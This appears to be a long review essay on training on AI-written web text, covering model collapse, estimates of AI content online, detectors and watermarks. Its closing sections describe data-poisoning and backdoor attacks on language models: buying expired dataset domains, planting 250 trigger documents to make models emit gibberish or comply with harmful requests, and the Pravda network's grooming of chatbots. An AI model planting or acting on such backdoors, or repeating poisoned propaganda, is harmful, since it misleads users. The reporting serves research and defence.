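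Their argument about shrinking variety depends on how slowly the counting model loses all but one item. They calculate that with a dataset as large as all public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse begin. But rare facts disappear much sooner.

Two of Schaeffer and colleagues' conditions are open to doubt. They expect synthetic text online to improve because models are improving, but cheap models and careless use can still fill the web with bad text. They note that some of the reassuring proofs require that the output of synthetic data grow no faster than linearly, and a rapidly growing population of agents could break that condition. They acknowledge that their conditions may be wrong or change, and that someone could reasonably prefer to be overcautious.

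### Many models sharing one web

Most of these studies follow a single line of models, each learning from its predecessor. On the web, a new model is trained on text from many other models, which learned from partly different data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, tested this kind of mixed training with pairs and trios of language models.

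One experiment used two copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same collection of books, but one was also trained on science questions and the other on school mathematics problems. In every later generation, each model was trained on a fixed amount of data drawn from its original data and from a shared pool of synthetic text from both models. The table shows the loss (lower is better) after 15 generations.

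| Model and test | At the start | Original data only | Half original, half synthetic | Synthetic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Models trained on the half-and-half mixture stayed about as good at their own subject and became much better at the other one, because the synthetic text contained information they had never seen. When trained on synthetic text alone, the mathematics model lost much of its skill in mathematics.

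The models also became more alike, which left them less to gain from training on each other's output. Vu and colleagues compared the meaning of the two models' answers on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. When the models trained on the mixture, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. When each model trained only on original data, similarity fell in both subjects.

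The researchers fine-tuned existing models because they could not afford to train such models from scratch. The models also wrote their synthetic text in response to prompts from the human datasets. This kept the text on useful subjects, whereas AI-written text on the open web may not stay on them.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, describes the whole ecosystem with equations borrowed from the study of infectious diseases. There are two populations, collections of text and AI models. Models that trained on too much synthetic text "infect" the collections, and the collections infect new models. Cleaning a collection or retraining a model on clean text counts as recovery, but either can become infected again. The central quantity is the reproduction number

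R₀ = √[β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))],

where β is the rate of infection, γ the rate of recovery and μ the rate at which old text or old models go out of use. D stands for data and M for models. Contamination dies out if R₀ is below 1 and becomes permanent if it is above 1.

Wang obtained 1.10 in an optimistic scenario, 2.62 in a middle one and 6.63 in a pessimistic one, and calls all three illustrative. Several inputs are rough guesses. For example, to estimate how quickly people clean up text, Wang multiplied a detection accuracy of about 85% by the share of platforms assumed to use detectors, 12%. The optimistic figure is so close to 1 that a modest change in the inputs would reverse its meaning.

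A high R₀ is also weak evidence of harm. In the equations, a collection counts as infected once it holds enough synthetic text to make models measurably worse, but Wang estimated the infection rate from how common AI text is. The accumulation and mixing experiments show that AI text can be common without harming models.

The same paper includes over a thousand GPT-2 runs that tested whether training on text from several models is safer than training on text from one. When all the training text was synthetic, using several sources improved perplexity by about 2 points, which was barely statistically significant. When half the text was human, the benefit disappeared. In these tests, the amount of synthetic text mattered more than the number of models that produced it. But the sources were all GPT-2 models, so they had less to gain from each other's text than the specialist models in the Llama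 experiment.

### Text made for training

Large experiments show how much synthetic text made for training can help. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Feiyang Kang and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of text. They compared ordinary Common Crawl pages with two kinds of synthetic text. The first was crawled pages rephrased in clear, encyclopedic English or as questions and answers. The second was new "textbooks" that a model wrote from keywords or outlines taken from the crawl.

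| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third rephrased pages, two thirds web pages | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web pages | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web pages | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

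In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. This figure is approximate because the search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. Rephrased text from a model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse.

These results appear to conflict with *Strong Model Collapse*, which predicts that any fixed share of flawed synthetic data limits progress. Kang and colleagues project that every mixture they tested would eventually beat web pages alone. The difference probably arises because the crawl was flawed too. The theory assumes that the real data match the test exactly, but the researchers used an unfiltered crawl and tested the models on more varied and often cleaner text. Much of the crawl would count as synthetic under the theory's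 definition. Rephrasing cleaned up the text, so its advantage would probably be smaller over the heavily filtered pages that developers normally use.

Each model was also trained only once, so the study cannot show what happens when later models rephrase the output of earlier ones. The study relied on average loss, although it found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than the crawl.

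The difference between rephrased pages and synthetic textbooks suggests that some synthetic text helps because it keeps information from its source. A rephrased page may include facts that the rewriting model never learned, while a textbook generated from a few keywords contains mostly what the model had already learned, including its mistakes. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach for mathematics, a system called SynthLLM that builds training material from existing documents.

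Checking adds information in another way. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of mathematics problems correctly. If a developer trains the next model on all the answers, 70% of them are wrong. Now suppose a checking program accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Of the answers that pass, 79% are correct:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

The next model can then outperform the one that generated its training data, because the checker added knowledge which that model lacked. This works best where checking is easy, as with arithmetic or code. Checking is much harder for history or medical advice, and a checker that rewards only familiar answers would worsen the loss of rare ones.

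Some AI text on the open web has been checked or corrected in a similar way. A programmer may run a model's code before posting it, and an editor may correct a draft. Other pages go online without anyone reading them. Crawlers collect both kinds, usually without any label to distinguish them.

Developers who make their own synthetic text also know how much of it they are using. Kang and colleagues could try ten proportions and keep the best one. When synthetic text is unlabelled, nobody can set the proportion or be sure that the text used for comparison is free of it. The "natural" web pages in Kang and colleagues' experiment came from Common Crawl, and some of those may have been machine-written.

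## Measurements of how much of the web AI has written

Web pages rarely state whether a person or an AI wrote them, so estimates of AI text online rely on detectors, programs that judge authorship from the wording alone. Published estimates range from 10% to 74%, in large part because some researchers looked only at new articles and others looked at everything a crawler can reach.

### How detectors work

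Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, trains its detectors on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Binoculars, a free detector that needs no labelled examples, measures how improbable a text is under one language model, relative to how improbable a second, similar model's predictions are under the first. Language models tend to produce probable words, so a low score suggests that AI wrote the text.

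Both kinds of detector can flag human text as AI (a false positive) or pass AI text as human (a miss). Researchers can measure false positives fairly well because very little AI text was online before 2022, so a flag on an older page is almost certainly wrong. Misses are harder to measure because the miss rate depends on which model wrote the text.

If p is the true share of AI text, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, the detector flags a share

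q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

### Estimates for new pages

Graphite, the marketing company behind the *RAG Collapse* simulations, published the best-known estimate in October 2025 in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*. Graphite took 65,000 English-language articles dated 2020 to 2025 from Common Crawl and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector Surfer attributed at least half of it to AI. AI articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, and the two were roughly level through May 2025. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* gives Surfer's estimated error rates as 4.2% false positives and 0.6% false negatives.

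Graphite has since replaced that study with a better one, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which covers 55,400 articles and averages the results of three commercial detectors. It puts the AI share at 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026 and finds that the earlier figures were 3.3 percentage points too high on average. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of the articles from before ChatGPT. To measure misses, Graphite had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed 0.1% to 2.0% of them on average. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had edited.

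The sample includes only pages with a publication date and article markup, which is code that identifies a page as an article to search engines. It therefore probably overrepresents publishers who care about search rankings, and provides little evidence about shops, forums or personal sites. Graphite also has a commercial interest, because it advises companies on how to appear in search results and chatbot answers. Its claim that mass-produced AI articles perform poorly there gives companies a reason to hire an agency.

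Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, reported a much higher figure. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reported AI-generated text in 74.2% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025. The study also served as advertising, because Ahrefs was about to release the detector to its customers. The 74.2% includes any page with some AI text. In a message to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Gandon (2026) quotes the full breakdown, in which 2.5% of the pages were wholly AI, 25.8% wholly human and 71.7% a mixture.

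Graphite counts a page that is 60% AI text as AI, while Ahrefs counts it as a mixture. This difference could explain why Graphite classified 50% of articles as AI and Ahrefs 2.5% of pages, but only if mixtures were common, and Graphite's detectors rarely reported them. GPTZero labelled 6.4% of the articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. The samples differ, but mixtures are unlikely to make up most new pages and almost no new articles. The large mixed category in the Ahrefs study may reflect its detector more than how people write.

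Researchers from Imperial College London and Stanford University studied new websites with the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages. They found that about 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to heise online's *One-third of new websites are AI-generated*. *Dead Internet Theory Is 17% of the Way to Becoming Reality* puts the share written entirely by AI at 17.6% as of May 2025, which is between the two earlier figures.

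### Estimates for the whole web

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl releases. In the July 2026 release, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. The 35% figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these pages are not a random subset. The study's detector, Open Pangram, a free version of Pangram's, flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT.

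Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, on 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl releases. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used Pangram's free detector, Open Pangram, on all pages and Binoculars as a second detector on English pages, then applied the correction above with separate error rates for different kinds of page. As a check, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022. It flagged only two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, which confirms that Open Pangram's flags on old pages were false positives.

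Both teams ran Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl, but Visokay and colleagues' estimate for pages only in English is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's 10%. Detector errors explain only a little of the difference. Correcting for a 1% false positive rate and the 27.5% miss rate that Visokay and colleagues measured on English text raises Pew's estimate to about 13%.

The rest probably comes from how the teams prepared the text and where they set the detector's threshold. Pew analysed the full body text of each page, which usually includes menus and footers. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages where it was under 500 characters. Their threshold also produced more false positives on old English-language pages, 4.5% against Pew's 1%, which suggests it also caught lighter AI editing. They give a range of 22.9% to 24.4% around their main estimate, but that range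 doesn't account for these differences in method.

*DeGenTWeb* counts whole websites, classifying each as mostly machine-written or not based on 15 of its pages. Using several pages largely cancels the detector's errors on single pages, and only 0.12% of human-written test sites were misclassified. The headline figure for early 2026 is 20.9%, but it covers only the 2,839 sites whose earliest sampled page dates from that half-year, so it is closer to a share of new sites than of all sites. Across all 117,069 sampled sites, which go back to 2020, 7.3% were mostly machine-written.

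| Source | What it counted | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, 2025 | New English articles, at least half AI | Surfer | About 50% by May 2025 |
| Graphite, 2026 | New English articles, mostly AI | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 49.9% in early 2026 |
| Law | New pages with any AI text | Ahrefs' own | 74.2% in April 2025 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages with significant signs of AI | Open Pangram | 10% in July 2026 |
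| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% in August 2026 |
| *DeGenTWeb* | New English sites that are mostly AI text | Binoculars | 20.9% in early 2026 |

All of these measurements are far below a 2022 forecast from Europol, the European Union's police agency. Its report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

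Whether growth has slowed is less clear. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50% for five quarters. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If pages are replaced at a constant rate and half of the new ones are AI-written, the overall share should rise more slowly as it approaches 50%. The acceleration may mean that pages are being replaced faster, or that AI text is spreading to kinds of page that Graphite excluded.

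### Where the text is and who publishes it

AI text is most common in obscure parts of the web. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites that many important sites link to. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and on 11.6% of pages in the highest. The figure for the highest tier is an average across hundreds of very different domains, including Wikimedia's, so it is not an estimate for Wikipedia. The two lowest tiers accounted for almost four-fifths of the increase in AI text since December 2021. About 6% of pages on government and university sites (.gov and .edu) contained AI text, compared with 29.5% on .com sites.

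Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generates up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as the question-and-answer site Quora.

Search engines filter out some AI-written text. According to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*, the marketing company Graphite found that 86% of top Google results were human-written. eMarketer's *Google doesn't penalize AI content* reports a study by Ahrefs, another marketing company, in which 86.5% of top-ranking pages contained some AI text. These findings can both be true because Graphite counts a page with a few AI-written paragraphs as human-written, and Ahrefs found that only 4.6% of the pages were entirely AI-written.

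*DeGenTWeb*, a study from outside the marketing industry, ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 and classified 13.6% of the sites in the results as mostly machine-written, close to the 14% that Graphite's figure implies for Google. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as the others.

None of these studies can distinguish pages an agent posted on its own from pages where a person pasted in a chatbot's answer. The available clues point to ordinary commerce, which requires no rogue agent. In *DeGenTWeb*'s Common Crawl sample, about 80% of the mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, such as advertising or selling a service, compared with 60% of other sites. The largest group with a shared owner was 18 sites using the same advertising account. They carried over 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes, and each site credited all its articles to a single invented author.

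### From the web to a training set

Even an exact figure for the share of AI text on new pages would not give the share in a training set. The first reason is that developers also use old pages. Visokay and colleagues count 36 releases of Common Crawl between ChatGPT's launch and August 2026, so at least 68 of the 104 releases used for *Olmo 3* predate ChatGPT. Vu and colleagues conclude from published reports on the Llama, GPT and Phi models that developers generally reuse some older data and add newly collected text.

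Removing duplicates partly offsets this, because it probably raises the share of recent text and therefore the share of AI text. An old page may appear in dozens of releases but counts only once after deduplication, while newly generated pages tend to differ from each other.

Quality filters could raise or lower the share of AI text. Every page that *DeGenTWeb* used to classify a site had already passed a standard set of quality rules, so such rules let machine-written sites through. The scoring program for *Olmo 3* was trained partly on chatbot conversations, so it may have given AI text higher ratings.

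The last step is to set the mixing weights, which determine how much each source contributes. In an invented example, a third of a crawl dates from after ChatGPT's release and 35% of this newer part is AI text, so AI text makes up about 12% of the whole crawl. If the quality filter is twice as likely to keep an AI page as a human one, the share rises to 21%. If it is half as likely, the share falls to 6%. If the crawl then makes up 76% of the final mix, as in *Olmo 3*, and the other sources contain no AI text, the training set would contain between 5% and 16%. Developers' choices account for most of the difference between training sets built from the same web.

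### What a filter leaves behind

Developers could also run a detector on the crawl and delete the pages it flags. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages, 200 written by AI and 800 by people. A detector that misses 10% of the AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones would flag 180 AI pages and 40 human pages. The measured AI share would be 22%, close to the true 20% because the two errors partly cancel. Deleting the flagged pages would leave 780 pages, 20 of them (2.6%) written by AI, and would remove 5% of the human pages.

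The next table repeats the calculation with other miss rates. Visokay and colleagues measured the 27.5% rate for Open Pangram on English text and the 64% rate on non-English text.

| AI text the detector misses | Measured AI share | AI share left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 2.6% |
| 27.5% | 18.5% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 14% | 11.6% |
| 64% | 11.2% | 14.4% |
| 100% | 4% | 20.8% |

With a miss rate of 50%, the filtered text is still 11.6% AI, more than four times as much as before. The measured share drops to 14%, so a worse detector makes the web appear cleaner. In the last row, the filter deletes only human text, so the AI share goes up.

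The last row is realistic for some recent models. *DeGenTWeb* reports that its method identified none of the 67 test sites the researchers built in September 2026 with Wix's newly updated AI website builder. A year earlier, the method had caught nearly all the Wix sites. It also missed every test site made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. The researchers suspect that newer models also caused a dip in their estimates for the second half of 2025.

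Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small follow-up test, including pages from the new Wix sites, but it costs far more to run than Binoculars. *DeGenTWeb* puts the cost of classifying 100,000 sites at over $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars. At those rates, assuming 15 pages per site, checking the 9.7 billion documents that *Olmo 3* had left after removing duplicates would cost more than $600 million with Pangram and about $2 million with Binoculars. A large developer could presumably negotiate a discount or train its own detector, but a university could not afford anything close to $600 million.

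False positives also do more damage than the 5% in the example suggests, because they are spread unevenly. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of old pages in English but 28.5% of old pages that combined English with another language. A developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose more than a quarter of the human text in that group, so a filter meant to protect variety could reduce it. Binoculars tends to flag famous passages that language models have memorised, and *DeGenTWeb* misclassified a website that hosts the Bible.

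*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection of text at once instead of judging individual pages. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare word sequences occur, and how much three small language models disagree about how probable the text is, then compares the results with text from before the spread of chatbots. In a training test, contamination did not make the model less accurate, so the test could not show that removing it helped. The test also suggested a risk in deleting more text than was contaminated. The experiments were small, but they raise a reasonable doubt about whether aggressive filtering is worth the loss of uncontaminated text.

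*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* uses epidemic equations to model the spread of contamination by AI text. The rate at which people detect and remove AI text affects that spread more than any other input in the model, though Wang notes that this ranking depends on the ranges assumed for the inputs. The equations also leave out human text that filters remove by mistake.

### Text that needs no detector

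Web crawls from before late 2022 are the simplest source of text that people almost certainly wrote, but the supply is fixed. The stored copy itself has to be that old, because an older website may now hold machine-written text. About two-thirds of the mostly machine-written sites that *DeGenTWeb* found through Bing existed before 2023. One address, CGS.org, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blog posts about subjects from weather to tattoos.

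**Watermarks.** A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds as it writes. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Human text uses favoured words about 50% of the time. If g of T words are favoured, the detector calculates

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

If 130 of 200 words are favoured, z is about 4.2, a score that fewer than one in 50,000 human texts would reach by chance. The test is far more reliable than judging style, but it works only if the model's developer added the watermark and shares the key or a detection tool. Text without a watermark may still be AI-written, because thorough rewriting removes the pattern and anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can switch the watermark off.

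**Provenance records** are signed statements about who made a document and with what tools. They can prove that a text has not changed since a known publisher signed it, but not that the publisher wrote it without AI. The records are lost when someone copies the words to another page. Most of the web has no such records, so a developer who accepted only signed text would have to discard nearly everything.

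A licensing contract tells the developer where the text came from, but Sadeddine and colleagues point out that such deals suit large publishers, because small newspapers and blog owners cannot realistically negotiate with every AI company. A licence also doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, in which about 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly at small local outlets. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and models trained on it outperformed models trained on earlier openly licensed collections. Old public-domain books were written before AI could have produced them, but recent openly licensed web pages may contain AI-written text, just as other recent pages may.

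A developer can combine these methods, for instance by using old crawls for general knowledge and licensed news for recent events. The methods still work least well for obscure sites with little money and few links. These sites hold much of the rare material that models lose first, and AI text is spreading fastest on them.

### Whether frontier models have become worse

No public evidence shows that contamination has made a frontier model, one of the most capable models available, worse. To show this, a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in how much unintended AI text is in their training data. That would be very expensive at this scale, and outsiders cannot do it without the training data. Vu and colleagues found that the report on GPT-3 named its main training sources, including Common Crawl and Wikipedia, while the report on GPT-4 gave no information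 about its sources. Sadeddine and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish information about their training data, but a list of sources would not show which pages AI wrote.

Frontier models have kept improving at mathematics, programming and other tests while AI text has grown from almost nothing to perhaps a quarter of the web. This is good evidence against the strongest claim about contamination, that it soon ruins new models, but weaker evidence that it does no harm. Developers have also used more computing power, better training methods and carefully made synthetic text, and the resulting gains could hide harm from contamination. Nobody knows how well the same models would have done with cleaner data.

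The tests are also poorly suited to detecting whether a model's style or knowledge has narrowed. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, and a model that finds it gets full marks even if its style is narrow or it knows little about obscure subjects. The experiments by Drayson and colleagues showed that a model can narrow in this way and still have a fairly good average score. A frontier model could likewise lose rare facts and unusual ways of writing while its test scores rose.

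Web text shows signs of becoming more uniform. The Internet Archive study found that content had become less diverse, but did not find other feared effects. Bestvater and colleagues compared pages published after ChatGPT's release in crawls from 2023 and 2026. Dashes used to break up sentences had become about twice as frequent, and words typical of AI writing, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled in frequency. Later models may learn from this text, but these changes are not direct evidence about the models themselves.

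A direct test would be to ask successive models about obscure facts and have them answer the same open-ended questions many times, to see whether newer models answer fewer factual questions correctly or repeat themselves more. AI text from the web would be only one possible cause of such a decline. Developers also train models to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, which can itself make their writing more uniform.

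## Poisoning experiments with a few hundred documents

Data poisoning means placing text where developers will collect it for training, so that it changes how the trained model behaves. A poisoner can concentrate the text on one phrase or claim that almost nobody else writes about, and then its share of the training set hardly matters. Most AI text on the web is spread thinly over many subjects, so its effect on a model depends on its share.

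The simple model that only counts things shows why. Suppose that k planted documents follow a certain phrase with the poisoner's text, and m ordinary documents follow it with something else. A model that estimates probabilities by counting will continue the phrase with the planted text with probability

k / (k + m).

The formula does not include the number of training documents without the phrase. If 10,000 ordinary documents contain the phrase, 250 planted ones give the planted text a probability of about 2.4%. If no ordinary document contains the phrase, the probability is 100%.

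An average score would miss this kind of damage. *Strong Model Collapse* gives a formula in which the harm from synthetic text is proportional to the square of its share. In the largest experiment so far, a share of 0.00016% was enough to poison a model, and the square of that share is less than three parts in a trillion.

### Buying part of a dataset

Many early studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether that was realistic. They looked at ten popular image datasets, most of which pair each picture with a caption. The publishers distribute lists of web addresses instead of the pictures, so each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later users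 download from it.

The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought a few of the expired domains, put no pictures on them and logged the requests. If they had put altered pictures there, over 800 downloads of the ten datasets could have included them.

They also tested the effect by replacing 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

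Wikipedia text was exposed in another way, because developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is online when a copy is made stays in that copy. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 team's estimate that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

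Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. The one suspicious domain in the dataset they could check most closely served advertisements. After they warned the publishers, six of the ten datasets added checks that let users confirm that a picture has not changed since the list was made. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared still lacked these checks. The checks also do not protect against a page that was already poisoned when a crawler first collected it, which is the usual worry with text.

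### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues are from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, several universities and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. The team tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

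The researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. The behaviour here was writing gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure.

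| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share that came from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. After the trigger, the perplexity of the models' text rose by more than 200 points, and Souly and colleagues regard a rise of 50 as noticeable gibberish. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The largest models were no better protected than the smallest, even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

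The counting formula predicts that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. It also predicts, wrongly, that one document would be enough. A neural network's parameters change only slightly at each training step, so it must be trained on the pattern repeatedly. The researchers suspect that success depends on how many steps include poisoned text, because the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they put more in each step.

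Further tests supported the main result. The team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The team also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Complying with harmful requests is much worse than producing gibberish, but fine-tuning data does not usually come straight from a web crawl, so a poisoner would have to get examples into it some other way.

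The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. The number of documents needed stayed constant across a twentyfold range of model sizes, so it is plausible that the same number would work on larger models, but this is an extrapolation. More complex behaviours, such as an agent taking a harmful action in one particular situation, might require more documents.

It is also unclear how long such a backdoor lasts. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive safety training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

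The team also put the documents directly into the training set, bypassing collection and filtering. If poisoned pages survived at the same rate as crawled pages did for *Olmo 3*, about one in eighty, an attacker would need to get 20,000 into the crawl for 250 to reach the training mix. But most of the pages removed for *Olmo 3* were duplicates, foreign-language pages and obvious spam. About a third of the pages left after those steps reached the mix, so an attacker whose pages all passed them would need fewer than 800. Gibberish pages would get through less often than that, and fluent falsehoods probably more often.

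These 250 documents are not comparable to the 564 junk documents that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, because text that is bad in many different ways doesn't teach a model to connect one phrase with one response. A backdoor is also a narrower harm than model collapse. A person who never enters the trigger, and whose chatbot never reads a page that contains it, would not notice anything.

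### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence chatbots by mass publishing is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. It appeared in April 2022, and the French agency Viginum identified it in February 2024, according to AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that publish nothing original, only material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

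The research group American Sunlight Project recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that it found the sites so hard for people to use that their main purpose seemed to be automated collection. It called the practice "LLM grooming". Other evidence suggests that people working for Russia have this aim, though it doesn't show that they have succeeded. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises leaked documents, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a different Russian operation plans reference websites for AI developers to collect and sets monthly quotas for influencing AI systems.

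NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. About a third of the other answers with Pravda links treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

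The choice of questions explains much of the gap. All 34 answers that referred to Pravda came from narrow questions, either NewsGuard's own or ones the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites because of data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. They also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and that it chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. However, their own audit was small and took place on a single day. Its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, so they amount to far fewer than 416 independent tests.

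Later audits fit the same pattern. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports a 2026 investigation by the German broadcaster NDR. Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* describes how the British think tank Demos tested claims from a different Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. GDI, which monitors disinformation, deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

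| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims spread by Pravda | 33.5% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda claims, both obscure and widely debunked | 5% supported the claim, 8% referred to Pravda |
| NDR, in Centrum.cz | Not specified | 2 of 30 queries produced a Pravda source |
| Demos, in Lasi.lv | 50 narratives from the sanctioned outlet | 16.6% used its content in a way that could spread it |
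| GDI | Data voids | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or aligned sites |

The rates measure different things, so the table is not a ranking of chatbots. It does suggest that propaganda, like triggers, has more influence where there is little competing text. A handful of articles can dominate the answer to a question nobody else has written about, while three million have little influence on a question that thousands of reliable pages answer.

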